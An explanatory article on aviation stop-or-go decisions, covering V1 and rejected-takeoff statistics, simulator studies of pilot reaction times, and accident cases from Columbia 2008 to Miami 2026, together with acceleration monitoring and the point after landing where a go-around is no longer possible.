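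That limit depends on estimates, because nobody kept complete records of rejected takeoffs across the world's airlines and the FAA extrapolated from documented events. Van Es used pilots' reports and estimated one rejection in 1,800 takeoffs instead of one in 3,000. If that rate applied to the FAA's 430 million takeoffs, with the same 2 per cent of rejections above 120 knots, the limit would fall to about 2 per cent. Both limits cover high-speed stops that began before V1 as well as after it. The risk is presumably higher for stops that begin after V1, but neither collection contains the total number of such stops, which is needed to calculate it.

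There is better evidence that continuing is usually safe. The FAA reviewed the accident records and found virtually no airline flight on which the crew continued the takeoff and the aircraft then could not fly. A crash after a continued takeoff is hard to overlook, so the lack of such cases is stronger evidence than the lack of reports about uneventful flights. But the evidence is incomplete, because some crews whose aircraft could not fly will have rejected the takeoff, so those flights don't appear among the continued takeoffs.

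Both studies also judged the decisions in hindsight, when the analysts knew that the bang had been a tyre and that the warning had been false. The FAA concedes that nobody can be certain what would have happened in every event if the pilot had continued, and that an analyst cannot see the situation as the crew did. Van Es notes that most of the pilots believed they were making the right decision.

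### Deciding in time and stopping late

Van Es found that pilots decided to stop before V1 but began stopping after it in 17 per cent of the NLR events up to 1993 and 11 per cent of the later ones, and counted the fall as some improvement. But every pilot in the sample began stopping after V1, so the share who also made the decision after V1 rose from 83 to 89 per cent. Some of these pilots may have noticed the problem before V1 and spent the intervening seconds working out what it was, but the study does not show whether they did.

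A pilot has to notice the fault, decide, call out and act, and simulator studies have timed parts of this sequence. In 1970 the Australian airline Qantas had pilots fly what they thought were normal takeoffs and then failed an engine just before V1. In 86 per cent of cases somebody called out the problem in less than two seconds. Only 65 per cent of the pilots then acted within two seconds of the call, and 17 per cent took more than four. An aircraft accelerating at 4 knots per second gains 16 knots in four seconds.

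The Qantas figures are of limited use for checking V1. The fastest group includes everyone who took less than two seconds over a single step, so it may include both pilots who met the one-second allowance before V1 and pilots who did not. Van Es also does not give the number of pilots, and the study was already 40 years old when Van Es cited it.

Harris and Khan (2003), at Cranfield University, tested experienced airline pilots in a simple Boeing 747 simulator. They measured how long the pilots took to respond when someone called for a rejected takeoff at different speeds. The average response time fell as the aircraft went faster, perhaps because the pilots felt more urgency, then rose again close to V1. Van Es concluded that pilots need more time near V1. The pilots may also have been weighing whether it was still right to stop, although the experiment cannot show what they were thinking.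 Because the pilots responded to a call, the results do not include the time needed to recognise a fault.

Van Es compared these results with five real accidents. The crews took 0.8 to 4.0 seconds to act after recognising the problem, with an average of 2.8. These accidents show that delays of several seconds happen outside the simulator, but not how common they are, since crews that act quickly are less likely to have an accident.

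Another delay can arise when the first officer is flying and the captain decides to stop. Roberson and Shontz (1992) tested this and other situations at Boeing in *A Study of Decision Making and Performance in Rejected Takeoffs*. Forty-eight captains, half Boeing instructors and half line pilots from five airlines, flew a Boeing 737 simulator on a runway only just long enough for the aircraft's weight. The order of the faults varied so that practice would not favour one over another.

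The FAA printed the results in the training aid. After an engine failure 8 knots before V1, captains who were flying stopped with an average of 500 feet of runway left. When the first officer was flying, the average was 430 feet. In seven of those 21 stops the first officer also carried out the stop, and the average was 320 feet. That puts the average for the other 14, in which the captain took over, at about 485 feet, nearly the same as when the captain was flying from the start. The handover itself seems to have used little extra runway. Crews lost more runway when the captain had to decide, say so and wait for the first officer to act. The first officer also had difficulty reaching the speedbrake lever.

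Boeing recommended that the captain both call and carry out every rejected takeoff, and many airlines adopted the rule. The evidence for the recommendation was thin. In the original tests, experienced Boeing training captains acted as first officers, all the tests used one aircraft type, and the least favourable result rests on seven stops (six, according to van Es). Boeing later repeated the tests with a large group of pilots from one airline, including real first officers. According to van Es, this made Boeing more confident in its recommendation, but the NLR study contains no figures from the later tests.

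### A rule for engines, judgement for most other faults

The Boeing study also shows how differently pilots respond to different faults. Each captain flew one normal takeoff and seven with a fault:

| Fault | Speed at the fault | Pilot flying | Captains who stopped, of 48 | Average runway left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | 8 knots below V1 | Captain | 25 | 500 ft |
| Engine failure | 8 knots below V1 | First officer | 21 | 430 ft |
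| Engine failure | 2 knots above V1 | Captain | 1 | Overran by 350 ft |
| Engine failure | 2 knots above V1 | First officer | 0 | None stopped |
| Fire warning | 5 knots below V1 | Captain | 11 | 430 ft |
| Burst tyre | 10 knots below V1 | Captain | 15 | Overran by 200 ft |
| Caution light | 10 knots below V1 | Captain | 7 | 640 ft |

When an engine failed just after V1, the crews continued in 95 of 96 takeoffs. When it failed just before V1, about half continued and half stopped. Many captains said they privately subtracted 5 to 20 knots from V1 and would not stop above that lower speed on a short runway. The crews who stopped had, on average, several hundred feet of runway to spare. Captains were flying in 70 of the takeoffs that continued with a failed engine, and none of those ended in a crash.

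The results were much worse for the burst tyre, which the captains could detect only by a vibration. Almost a third of them rejected the takeoff. The simulator reduced the braking force by a quarter to represent the damaged wheel, and 12 of these 15 captains ran off the end of the runway. The 15 also took 0.6 seconds longer to react than captains who rejected the takeoff for a fire warning. Seven captains rejected the takeoff when the caution light showed that a hydraulic pump was overheating, although Boeing and most airlines advised crews not to do so for that light alone.

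An engine failure is easier to judge because the crew can check the instruments, compare the speed with V1 and follow a rule. Van Es points out that designers and regulators give pilots little or no comparable guidance on most other faults. But pilots also practise engine failures more. American rules required airlines to simulate an engine failure near V1, and in 1990 the National Transportation Safety Board found that most airlines it examined trained crews on little else. A pilot who felt a tyre burst at high speed had often never felt one before. Because engine failures had both a rule and more practice, the Boeing study cannot separate the effects of the two.

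It also places every fault other than an engine failure before V1, which leaves out the situation that matters most for the accident record. Nobody tested whether a captain who feels severe vibration after V1 will continue as reliably as one who loses an engine.

Knowing the rules better may not be enough to improve pilots' performance. Before the tests, the captains answered three short questions about V1 and stopping distances. Most gave an incomplete definition of V1, but the FAA found no correlation between their answers and their performance. This result sits uneasily with the training aid's aim of reducing accidents partly by improving pilots' knowledge, although three questions are a crude measure of knowledge. Company policy and training may matter more. Two airlines each supplied eight pilots, and those from one rejected almost twice as many takeoffs as those from the other. With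 so few pilots, the difference could still be due to the individuals.

A pilot may stop after V1 only if the aircraft is unsafe or unable to fly. This exception is easy to apply in some cases, such as the failure of several engines, but in most others the pilot has no reference to compare the situation with. British investigators wrote after a 1983 accident that judging a suspected tyre failure "calls for inspired guesswork aided only by experience". The pilot sits far from the wheels, often has no instrument that shows their condition, and must consider whether more than one tyre has burst, whether the pieces have damaged anything else and whether there may be a fire. The aircraft typically takes only four or five seconds to accelerate from 100 knots to V1.

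Severe vibration is particularly misleading. Van Es describes a captain who stopped well after V1 because of a bang and shaking stronger than anything he had felt in an aircraft. A tyre had burst, and pieces of it had passed through the outer casing of an engine and struck the fuselage, wing and flaps without damaging them. The aircraft stopped on the runway. The captain had concluded that the aircraft was unsafe, and the rule tells pilots to stop if they have reason to conclude that, although an analyst can call the decision wrong because the aircraft could have flown. Some of the stops that van Es counted as wrong may therefore have followed the rule as the pilot understood it.

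Even an engine failure can require judgement. Another captain had seen two birds over the runway and believed that two of the four engines were damaged, but a bird had entered only one. Engine problems accounted for 16 of the stops van Es judged wrong before the training aid (50 per cent) and 10 after it (31 per cent). Tyre and wheel problems rose from 5 (16 per cent) to 8 (25 per cent). This shift is consistent with training having helped most with the fault it covered best, but the counts are too small to show that, and van Es found no good explanation for the shift.

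Van Es recommended giving crews more "if–then" rules and practising faults other than engine failures. One such rule is the manufacturers' 20-knot limit for burst tyres, which the aviation news outlet AIN (2025) still gives as current advice. A pilot can apply it quickly if they know the bang was a tyre. Airlines have also written rules for other faults, but have not always agreed on them. A 1988 paper reprinted in the FAA training aid quotes British Airways as telling its 737 crews not to stop above 100 knots for an engine fire warning unless the engine had also lost thrust, whereas ICAO's training slides list engine fire among the reasons for a high-speed stop.

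The NLR sample ends in 2008, so its percentages may not describe today's crews. Individual later cases cannot show whether decisions have improved, but captains still face the same kind of judgement. The Honourable Company of Air Pilots' *Safety Briefing Note 17 Rejected Takeoffs* describes a 2021 case at Heraklion, in which the captain of an Airbus A320 rejected the takeoff after the nose had begun to rise, fearing that the aircraft would veer off the side of the runway. The aircraft did not overrun, but its nose came down hard enough to damage the landing gear and the airframe. Nobody noticed the damage, and a later crew had to turn back and land.

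## Four takeoffs that tested the rule

Four individual takeoffs show more than accident counts do about what a crew could see and hear when it had to decide. The captains at Columbia in 2008 and Ypsilanti in 2017 rejected the takeoff after V1, while the crews at Louisville in 2025 and Munich in 2026 continued.

### Columbia, 2008

Shortly before midnight on 19 September 2008, a Learjet 60 business jet with two pilots and four passengers began its takeoff from Columbia, South Carolina. The first officer called V1 at a little under 140 knots. About a second and a half later a tyre burst, and others soon followed. The pilots heard a loud rumbling, but no instrument showed where it came from. The first officer said "go", but the captain, who was flying, closed the throttles.

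Pieces of rubber from the burst tyres also damaged components in the wheel well that the captain needed to stop the aircraft, and its systems now registered that it was in the air. When she selected reverse thrust, the reversers closed again and the engines pushed the aircraft forward at high power. It ran off the end of the runway, crossed a road, hit an embankment and burned. Both pilots and two of the passengers died.

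The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named two causes. The operator had let the tyres become severely underinflated, and the captain had rejected the takeoff after V1, against her training and the standard procedure. The investigators also criticised the design of the reverser system, the pilots' teamwork, and how little the industry trained crews for burst tyres.

Shieff (2021), in *Go / No-Go*, cites Columbia as a case where continuing the takeoff would have been safer than stopping. Shieff also finds that pilots often mistake a burst tyre for an unsafe condition that justifies stopping at any speed. At Columbia, two pilots heard the same noise and reached opposite conclusions within a couple of seconds.

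### Ypsilanti, 2017

On 8 March 2017 an MD-83 airliner carrying 116 people, including the University of Michigan's basketball team, began its takeoff from Ypsilanti, Michigan, in a strong, gusting wind. The captain at the controls was new to the aircraft type. A check airman, an experienced pilot who supervises others, sat beside him and was in command.

V1 was 139 knots. The check airman called it, and a few seconds later called for rotation. The captain pulled back, then pulled harder, but the nose stayed down, and he rejected the takeoff. The aircraft reached 173 knots, 34 knots above V1, before it began to slow, and left the end of the runway at about 100 knots. The check airman objected to a stop above V1, and the captain answered that the aircraft wasn't flying. The check airman did not take the controls or try to reverse the decision. The aircraft came to rest beyond the airport fence,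 and everyone got out, one person with a minor injury.

The right elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that raises the nose, had jammed before the crew boarded. The aircraft had stood for two days near a large hangar, and gusts swirling round the building had forced the elevator past its normal travel. On this type, the control column moves small tabs on the elevators, and the airflow over the tabs moves the elevators, so the column moved normally when the crew checked the controls on the ground. The NTSB found that the crew had no means of detecting the jam before takeoff. It praised the captain's decision and the check airman's restraint, and credited the cleared safety area beyond the runway.

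The captain at Columbia had heard a noise that might have meant the aircraft was unsafe, while the captain at Ypsilanti had tried to fly and failed. The Ypsilanti captain was right to abort, even though doing so destroyed the aircraft. Rotation is the only direct test of whether an aircraft will lift its nose, and it comes at or after V1, so a crew whose aircraft fails that test no longer has enough runway to stop.

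### Louisville, 2025

On 4 November 2025 a UPS MD-11F, a three-engine cargo aircraft bound for Honolulu, took off from Louisville, Kentucky, with a crew of three. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the takeoff roll was uneventful until rotation. Just afterwards the left engine and the pylon attaching it to the wing broke away, and the burning engine passed over the fuselage.

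The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* describes the last 20 seconds of flight data. At about 17:13:11 the readings from the left engine became unreliable. The fire signal for that engine came on, and the throttle settings of the other two increased. The groundspeed then stayed at about 184 knots until three seconds before the data ended at 17:13:30, and the aircraft covered about 5,000 feet in those 16 seconds or so. The radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, never showed more than about 30 feet. The aircraft cleared the fence at the end of the runway, hit a warehouse roof with its left landing gear and crashed into the buildings beyond.

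The NTSB counts 14 deaths: the three crew members and 11 people on the ground. According to a footnote in its later update, one of the seriously injured died 51 days after the accident, which makes 15. The NTSB probably excludes this person because US rules class an injury as fatal only if death follows within 30 days.

The crew had hardly any choice left. V1 cannot exceed the rotation speed, so the aircraft had passed V1 before the engine came off. The flight data at that moment looked like an engine failure with a fire, and every crew trains to continue the takeoff when that happens after V1. An MD-11 can normally climb on two engines, and the crew had no way to know that this one would not except by trying.

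An aircraft braking from 184 knots as hard as the hypothetical twin used earlier to explain V1 would need about 4,300 feet to stop, plus the distance covered while the crew lowered the nose and closed the throttles. The two NTSB documents do not give the runway remaining when the engine separated, so it is unclear whether stopping could have saved those on board. Even if there was enough runway, a crew that stopped would have departed from the rule without the information to justify it.

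In 1979 an American Airlines DC-10, the type from which the MD-11 descends, lost its left engine and pylon during rotation at Chicago. It climbed to about 325 feet, rolled left and crashed, killing 273 people. The NTSB found at the time that the separation had cut hydraulic lines and let the slats on the left wing retract. Slats are panels along the front edge that help a wing lift at low speed. The crew slowed to the speed that the engine-failure procedure required, and at that speed the damaged wing stalled. In a simulator, pilots who knew about the damage could keep flying by staying faster. The Chicago crew could have kept flying the same way, but they had no means of knowing that. The Louisville crew, at 30 feet, may have had no way to recover, but the NTSB's performance study has yet to explain why their aircraft failed to climb and how it handled after the separation.

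The NTSB's *UPS Flight 2976 Crash During Takeoff*, the public page for the inquiry, is dated 14 January 2026 and gives preliminary information. The physical evidence so far points to the mount at the back of the pylon. Investigators found fatigue cracks in the metal lugs that held a bearing there and around the whole circumference of the bearing's outer ring. In 2011 Boeing told operators that such rings had failed four times on three aircraft. Boeing had concluded that a failure would not endanger a flight. It recommended a redesigned bearing as a replacement but did not rule out the old one.

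People on the ground had more time than the crew to find the problem, but the schedule did not require another detailed inspection before the accident. UPS had last inspected the mount in detail in October 2021 and had to repeat the inspection every 72 months. Boeing's letter gave a normal interval of 60 months, but the accident came after 48, so an inspection at that interval would also have been too late. A special inspection of the lugs was due only at 29,200 flights, and the aircraft had made 21,043.

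The FAA's training aid states that virtually no airline flight proved unable to fly after its crew chose to continue the takeoff. The Louisville crew continued and the aircraft could not climb, but the claim does not fit the accident neatly because the failure came after rotation, when the crew was no longer choosing between stopping and going. The claim remains a good guide for a pilot who hears a bang at V1 in an aircraft that has so far behaved normally, but it does not show that an aircraft damaged a few seconds later can fly. The word "virtually" is necessary because in 2000 an Air France Concorde continued its takeoff from Paris with a fuel fire, lost thrust and crashed.

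### Munich, 2026

On 15 August 2026, a Vietnam Airlines Boeing 787-9 with 287 people on board left Munich for Hanoi. The runway was more than 13,000 feet long (Schlappig, 2026, *Vietnam Airlines 787 Near-Disaster In Munich*). The aircraft used all of it and lifted off from the grass beyond.

The German Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation (BFU) published its interim report in September. Haße (2026) reports in *BFU-Zwischenbericht* that the flight recorder registered movement of both brake pedals at the left seat three seconds after the crew activated the takeoff mode, and more braking later in the roll. A 64-year-old captain was flying from that seat. The captain responsible for the flight sat on the jump seat, an extra cockpit seat without flight controls. Orient Aviation's *Investigators found brakes activated in Vietnam Airlines Munich incident* (2026) adds that investigators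 found tyre tracks from both main landing gears near a taxiway intersection.

The pilots' account comes from a preliminary report by Vietnam's aviation authority. They said the aircraft stopped accelerating for about two seconds roughly halfway down the runway, according to the Ghana News Agency's *Troubled take-off of Vietnam Airlines jet in Munich detailed in report* (2026). It then reached the critical speed for takeoff, which Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam Airlines crew’s account of what happened to Munich flight* (2026) identifies as V1, before it began to slow. The pilots judged that they could no longer stop safely, set maximum thrust and raised the nose.

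The Vietnam Airlines 787's tail struck the ground and some of the runway lights. RTL's *Die Beinahe-Katastrophe von München* (2026) reports that the aircraft ran about 240 metres past the runway end. According to FlyMag's *Vietnam Airlines 787 Suffers Tail Strike and Four Tire Failures*, the crew dumped fuel and returned to Munich, landing about two hours later. Nobody was hurt.

The BFU has not explained why the pedals moved. Pilots use the same pedals to steer during the takeoff roll and to brake. They push the whole pedal to steer and tilt its upper part with their toes to brake, so they can brake by accident. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, the AAIB (2011), described a commander who admitted having done so on earlier occasions. This makes accidental braking at Munich plausible but is not evidence that it happened. A recording of the pilots' conversation might have helped,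 but RTL reported that the cockpit recorder had overwritten the takeoff by the time investigators could use it.

If the pilots' account is accurate, they had a much better chance to stop when the acceleration first faltered. Half of that runway is about 6,500 feet, and the hypothetical twin needs 3,350 feet to stop from 150 knots, including the two-second allowance. A loaded 787 is a different aircraft, and brakes that have been dragging are hot and weaker than usual, but the margin still looks large. However, the pilots had little reason to stop, because a two-second pause in acceleration sets off no warning and can look like a gust. At an acceleration of 4 knots per second, losing 8 knots of headwind over two seconds would also hold the airspeed steady.

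### V1 is a speed, not a place

Pilots treat V1 as a point on the runway. This works on a normal takeoff because an aircraft that accelerates as planned reaches that speed at about the expected place. An aircraft that accelerates too slowly reaches V1 further along, so less runway remains than planned when the airspeed display shows the correct speed and the other pilot calls it.

At a steady acceleration a, an aircraft reaches speed V after a distance of V²/2a. If the acceleration falls by a quarter, the distance grows by a third. The hypothetical twin has a V1 of 150 knots, lifts off at 160 and is on a runway of 8,100 feet. With both engines running but something holding it back, it behaves like this:

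| Acceleration (knots per second) | Reaches V1 after | Last speed for a safe stop | Speed at runway end after a stop from V1 | Lifts off after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (normal) | 4,750 ft | 150 knots | 0 | 5,400 ft |
| 3.5 | 5,430 ft | 144 knots | 73 knots | 6,170 ft |
| 3 | 6,330 ft | 137 knots | 112 knots | 7,200 ft |
| 2.5 | 7,600 ft | 129 knots | 150 knots | 8,640 ft, beyond the end |

At an acceleration of 3 knots per second, the crew can no longer stop from V1 but can still take off, so the usual rule works. At 2.5 the rule fails, because once the aircraft passes 129 knots, the crew can neither stop on the runway nor lift off from it. This gap is like the dilemma zone at a yellow light, and it begins 21 knots before the V1 call, which is supposed to mark the limit. For this aircraft, the gap appears when acceleration drops by more than a third.

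At full force, the twin's brakes can slow it by about 6.7 knots per second, so braking at only 15 per cent of that force cuts its acceleration from 4 knots per second to 3. Braking at 22 per cent cuts it to 2.5. A pilot who feels a firm push from the engines may well not notice a drag of that size.

### Wrong figures

Brakes are an unusual cause of slow acceleration, and mistakes made before the aircraft moves are a more common one. On 22 May 2015, an Air France cargo flight took off from Paris with four pilots on board. The crew of the Boeing 777 were using performance figures calculated for a weight 100 tonnes too low. The French investigation bureau, the BEA, recorded no damage.

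Entering too low a weight causes two problems. The computer returns speeds that are too low, so the crew tries to rotate before the wing can carry the aircraft. It also chooses too little thrust, because airlines reduce engine wear by using only as much thrust as a takeoff needs, and a lighter aircraft needs less. If the hypothetical twin is 20 per cent heavier than the figure its crew entered, the same thrust accelerates it at 3.3 knots per second instead of 4, and it has to reach 175 knots instead of 160 to fly. It lifts off after 7,780 feet instead of 5,400, an increase of 44 per cent. If the crew rejects the takeoff at the V1 on its card, the aircraft needs about 9,050 feet of runway, but only 8,100 feet are available.

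A crew can also have the correct weight but less runway than they think. FlightGlobal describes a Qatar Airways 777 that joined a runway in Miami about 1,000 metres from its beginning, with 2,610 metres ahead. None of the four pilots realised how much runway they had given up. They became concerned as they approached V1, and the captain considered the speed, the acceleration and the runway left before deciding to continue. He recalled raising the nose with 300 metres remaining. The ground roll was 2,866 metres, about 256 more than the runway ahead of them when they started.

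In Berlin in September 2021, an Embraer 195-E2 began its takeoff from a different point on the runway than the one its crew had entered. The Dutch Safety Board's *Interim statement ‘Take-off with erroneous data, Embraer E195-2, Berlin Brandenburg Airport'* says the aircraft had 1,320 metres less runway than entered, and it lifted off at the very end. According to the investigation report on SKYbrary, the runway curves slightly, and the crew could not see the red lights at its end until about the time the aircraft reached its decision and rotation speeds. According to the same report, crews commonly stop if either pilot makes an unexpected call. A pilot with a vague doubt therefore has a reason to keep quiet, since speaking up may cause a high-speed stop.

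The Dutch Safety Board's *Airlines urged to learn more* describes takeoffs with wrong data as "not uncommon". Two happened at Melbourne in September 2023, eleven days apart, while a runway was shortened by 1,568 metres for resurfacing. Neither crew had taken the change into account, and both aircraft lifted off beyond the temporary end of the runway. Both were still rolling inside the 450-metre safety zone in front of the works, according to the ATSB's *Runway excursions on take-off* (2025).

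### Checking the acceleration

The obvious remedy is to check the acceleration as well as the speed. Some military pilots do this without special equipment. Before takeoff they calculate the speed they should have reached by a particular distance marker, and if they pass it more slowly, they stop.

A computer can continuously compare the aircraft's actual acceleration with that expected for the weight, thrust, temperature, wind and runway slope, and alert the crew if the difference grows too large. NASA developed and tested such a system in the 1980s and 1990s, with a display that also predicted where the aircraft could stop. Airbus later introduced a simpler monitor on the A350.

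An early check is very valuable because it lets pilots stop well below the last safe speed for a fault that might otherwise stay hidden until V1. The hypothetical twin normally reaches 100 knots after 2,110 feet. At an acceleration of 3 knots per second it takes 2,810 feet, a difference that a computer can easily measure. A crew that rejected the takeoff at that point would need about 1,600 feet to stop, with some 3,700 feet to spare.

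However, an acceleration monitor cannot detect every error in this group. At Miami and Melbourne, the aircraft may have accelerated normally on a runway that was too short. To catch that, a system needs the aircraft's position and the length of runway ahead, and at Melbourne its database would also have needed the temporary runway end. Airbus also sells checks of this kind, which compare the entered data and the aircraft's position before the takeoff begins. When they work, these checks are better than a warning during the takeoff roll because they prevent the mistake.

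A monitor's ability to detect a weight error also depends on which weight it uses. If the crew enters too low a weight and the system uses it, the aircraft accelerates more slowly than predicted and the system detects the error. But if the system gets the correct weight from another source, the slow acceleration matches its prediction, and it detects nothing wrong unless it also checks the distance.

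A monitor that checks only at one low speed misses problems that develop later, such as a pilot starting to brake at 110 knots. Extending the check up to V1 would catch them, but an alarm may then prompt the crew to stop when stopping is most dangerous. The FAA's rate is one stop from above 120 knots in every 150,000 takeoffs. If a monitor raised one false alarm per 100,000 takeoffs in that speed range, and crews obeyed it, there would be two and a half times as many high-speed stops. Designers suppress minor warnings at high speed to avoid prompting such stops.

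The case for an acceleration warning is strong below about 100 knots. Close to V1, a warning alone is of doubtful use, because slow acceleration has moved both limits and the pilot needs to know which one the aircraft has already passed. To be useful there, a system would have to recommend correctly whether to stop or go.

### Stop or go, right or wrong

Judged by what investigators have established so far, the four takeoffs fall into these places:

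| Decision | Right | Wrong | Neither worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Ypsilanti | Columbia | |
| Go | Munich, near the runway end | Munich, halfway along | Louisville |

Munich appears twice because the crew had two decisions to make. Continuing at the halfway point now looks like a wrong go, though the crew may have had no way of recognising that. By the time the aircraft neared the end of the runway, stopping would have sent it across the grass at high speed with 287 people and fuel for a flight to Hanoi, so going was the better choice, even with a damaged tail. Both entries are provisional until the BFU explains the braking and publishes its conclusions.

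The classification of Louisville is also provisional. If the performance study shows that the aircraft could have climbed with different handling, the accident will belong with Chicago in 1979, where the crew had a way to survive but could not have known of it. If it shows that no handling would have helped, the pilots had already passed their last abort mode when the engine came off, and only the people who designed, inspected and maintained the mount could have changed the outcome.

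## Landings and the point where a go-around is no longer possible

Unlike a crew that calls off a takeoff and stays on the ground, a crew that calls off a landing climbs away, which is called a go-around. The crew can do this at any point in the approach, and for some seconds after the wheels touch the runway they can still push the throttles forward and take off again.

Pilots have no landing equivalent of V1 to mark the point where a go-around is no longer possible. Instead, they treat selecting reverse thrust as the commitment to land. Boeing and Airbus both tell crews that they must then bring the aircraft to a full stop.

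### Why reverse thrust commits the crew

A thrust reverser redirects part of the engine's airflow forwards. To go around, the pilot has to stow the reversers, and the engines then have to speed up again. US certification rules allow an engine up to five seconds to go from flight idle to 95 per cent of takeoff thrust. An aircraft rolling at 120 knots covers about 1,000 feet in that time.

A reverser may also fail to stay closed. In 1978 the crew of a Boeing 737 landing at Cranbrook, Canada, selected reverse thrust, saw a snowplough on the runway and went around. One reverser opened again and the aircraft crashed, killing most of the people on board. The crew had an excellent reason to go around, but under the rule, pilots who have selected reverse thrust should brake, even towards an obstacle.

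The distances change when the hypothetical twin from the takeoff examples lands. It is lighter at the end of its flight, so it accelerates at 5 knots per second instead of 4. It touches down at 135 knots and needs 130 to fly again. Its engines take six seconds to recover thrust, and its speed stays constant during that time. Stowing the reversers adds three seconds.

| Speed when the crew decides | Runway needed to stop | Runway needed to lift off, reversers unused | Runway needed to lift off, reversers open |
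|---|---|---|---|
| 130 knots | 2,130 ft | 1,320 ft | 1,970 ft |
| 110 knots | 1,520 ft | 1,920 ft | 2,480 ft |
| 90 knots | 1,020 ft | 2,400 ft | 2,850 ft |
| 70 knots | 620 ft | 2,730 ft | 3,090 ft |

As the aircraft slows after landing, it needs less runway to stop and more to lift off again, unlike in a takeoff. If the crew has not used the reversers, the two distances are equal at about 117 knots, at a little over 1,700 feet each. If less runway than that remains at 117 knots, the aircraft can neither stop on the runway nor lift off from it.

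With the reversers open, stopping and going around need the same length of runway at about 127 knots, which this aircraft reaches very soon after touchdown. The manufacturers' rule therefore has almost no disadvantage on a dry runway, because stopping nearly always needs less runway by then. But on a surface slippery enough to halve the braking, a go-around with the reversers open would need less runway than stopping until the aircraft had slowed to about 102 knots. The risk that a reverser will not close is a good reason to keep the rule anyway.

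### Owatonna, 2008

On 31 July 2008, a Hawker 800 business jet on a charter flight from Atlantic City landed at Owatonna, Minnesota, then crashed while trying to go around, killing the two pilots and six passengers. The NTSB's *Crash During Attempted Go-Around After Landing* (2011) gives the probable cause as the captain's decision to go around late in the landing roll with too little runway left. The contributing factors it lists include poor coordination between the pilots and probable impairment from fatigue.

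The NTSB found that the aircraft touched down in the right part of the runway at the recommended speed, and that the captain probably braked hard enough at first. But he deployed the lift dump, which reduces lift as speedbrakes do, too late, so the aircraft slowed less than it should have.

The investigators concluded that if the captain had kept braking and accepted that he might run off the end, the aircraft would have come to rest in the safety area beyond the runway, which would most likely have prevented the accident or made it less severe. Although the captain was trying to fly, this was a wrong stop because he called off the landing. Like the captain at Columbia, who rejected a takeoff after V1, he chose an abort mode that was no longer available.

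The NTSB asked the FAA to require the flight manual of every turbine-powered aircraft, including types already in service, to give a "committed-to-stop point" after which crews should not attempt a go-around. Manufacturers would define the point, and airlines, charter operators and training schools would have to include it in their own manuals and training. The NTSB can only recommend such a rule, and the FAA decides whether to impose it.

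For the Hawker, the NTSB suggested using lift-dump deployment as the committed-to-stop point. The captain deployed the lift dump late, but under this rule he would still have had to stay on the ground once he did. Pilots do not need to calculate this point, and they cannot overlook it as they might a speed on a display, because they carry out the action themselves. But it does not depend on how much runway is left. If a crew deploys the lift dump late or not at all, the rule can still permit a go-around after one is no longer possible.

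### Miami, 2026

On 6 September 2026 a Boeing 767 freighter that 21 Air was flying for Amazon ran off the end of runway 30 at Miami and hit two vehicles. Five people on the ground died and three were seriously injured. The two pilots had minor injuries. The NTSB's *Runway Overrun of 21 Air Flight 7598* (2026) presents data from the plane's two recorders, but the times are preliminary and the recorders' clocks do not match exactly.

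About 71 seconds before touchdown, one pilot cautioned that they were too fast. That pilot kept commenting on the speed, but the other did not consistently answer. Automatic voices warned twice about the rate of descent and several times that the aircraft was too low. A pilot called for the last flap setting only ten seconds before touchdown, just before the automatic callout at 40 feet.

The aircraft crossed the start of the runway at a groundspeed of about 177 knots and touched down some 3,750 feet further on, according to Ryan (2026), in *NTSB*, an account of the preliminary report. The recorder data then show this sequence:

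| Time after touchdown | Groundspeed | What the recorder shows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 158 knots | The nose and right main wheels touch down |
| 7 seconds | 146 knots | The crew applies the brakes |
| 11 seconds | 134 knots | The left main wheels touch down |
| 15 seconds | 120 knots | The crew releases the brakes and advances the throttles for a go-around |
| 19 seconds | 117 knots | The crew returns the throttles to idle and brakes again |

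A pilot called for the go-around at about the time the throttles moved forward. Ryan reports that about 930 feet of runway remained at that point, and about 415 feet remained when the crew began braking again. The aircraft left the paved surface at about 113 knots and came to rest about 1,200 feet beyond the runway.

At 120 knots, an aircraft covers 930 feet in 4.6 seconds, less than the five seconds the rules allow for an engine to reach nearly full thrust. The aircraft slowed by 3 knots while the throttles were forward. Stopping was no longer possible either, because it would have required braking at almost 0.7 g, twice the figure for the hypothetical twin. There was probably too little runway left to go around or to stop even before anyone called for a go-around, although the NTSB has not said when that point was reached.

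Based on the recorded speeds, the aircraft covered roughly 3,600 feet between touchdown and the go-around attempt, so about 4,500 feet of runway remained when it landed. The twin would need about 3,100 feet to brake from 158 knots on a dry runway, plus the distance covered before the brakes took full effect. A stop might have been possible at touchdown, but thunderstorms were passing through and the 767 may not have braked as well as the twin.

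The Miami 767 crew changed plans twice, which probably made the overrun faster. *NTSB Flight Data Shows the Miami 767 Crew Called for a Go-Around* (De Vries, 2026) cites Airbus guidance against reversing a decision to reject a landing. That advice makes sense while the go-around can still succeed, but at Miami it would have meant running off the end of the runway under power. If the crew had kept braking at the rate of the previous four seconds instead of changing plans, the aircraft would have reached the end at about 103 knots rather than 113.

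The recorder shows no sign that the speedbrakes or reversers deployed. Corry (2026) writes in *NTSB reveals Air Boeing 767 crew attempted go-around before over-running Miami runway* that both sets of main wheels on a 767 must be on the ground before the reversers or automatic speedbrakes can work. The left wheels came down 11 seconds late, which may explain much of the delay, but the NTSB has not adopted that explanation. Pilots can also raise the speedbrakes by hand.

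Without reverse thrust, the crew never reached the manufacturers' usual commitment point. The runway ran out first.

The tower also cleared the aircraft to land without telling the crew the wind, although the FAA's rules required controllers to do so because there was a tailwind. The weather station recorded wind from 190 degrees at 17 knots, gusting to 26. On a runway heading of about 300 degrees, that is a tailwind of roughly 6 knots, or 9 in the gusts. The tailwind lengthened the landing but accounts for only a small part of the 177-knot groundspeed.

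The NTSB has not determined a probable cause, and its chair declined to characterise the data before investigators finish a study of the aircraft's performance, according to AVweb's *NTSB Data*. Investigators have not yet explained the crew's decisions or the missing speedbrakes and reversers. The final report is probably a year or more away.

### The earlier decision to continue

The Miami crew had a much better abort mode before touchdown, the go-around. Airlines usually require an approach to be stable by a set height, often 1,000 feet in cloud or 500 feet in clear weather. By then the aircraft should be on the correct path, close to its planned speed, set for landing and descending at a normal rate, typically no more than 1,000 feet per minute. If it is not, the crew should go around.

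The recorded callouts put the 767 at 1,000 feet about 41 seconds before touchdown and at 500 feet 14 seconds later, an average descent of about 2,100 feet per minute. The crew had not yet called for the final flap setting. The approach was unstable by the usual criteria, and the crew still had 27 seconds in which they could have gone around without using any runway.

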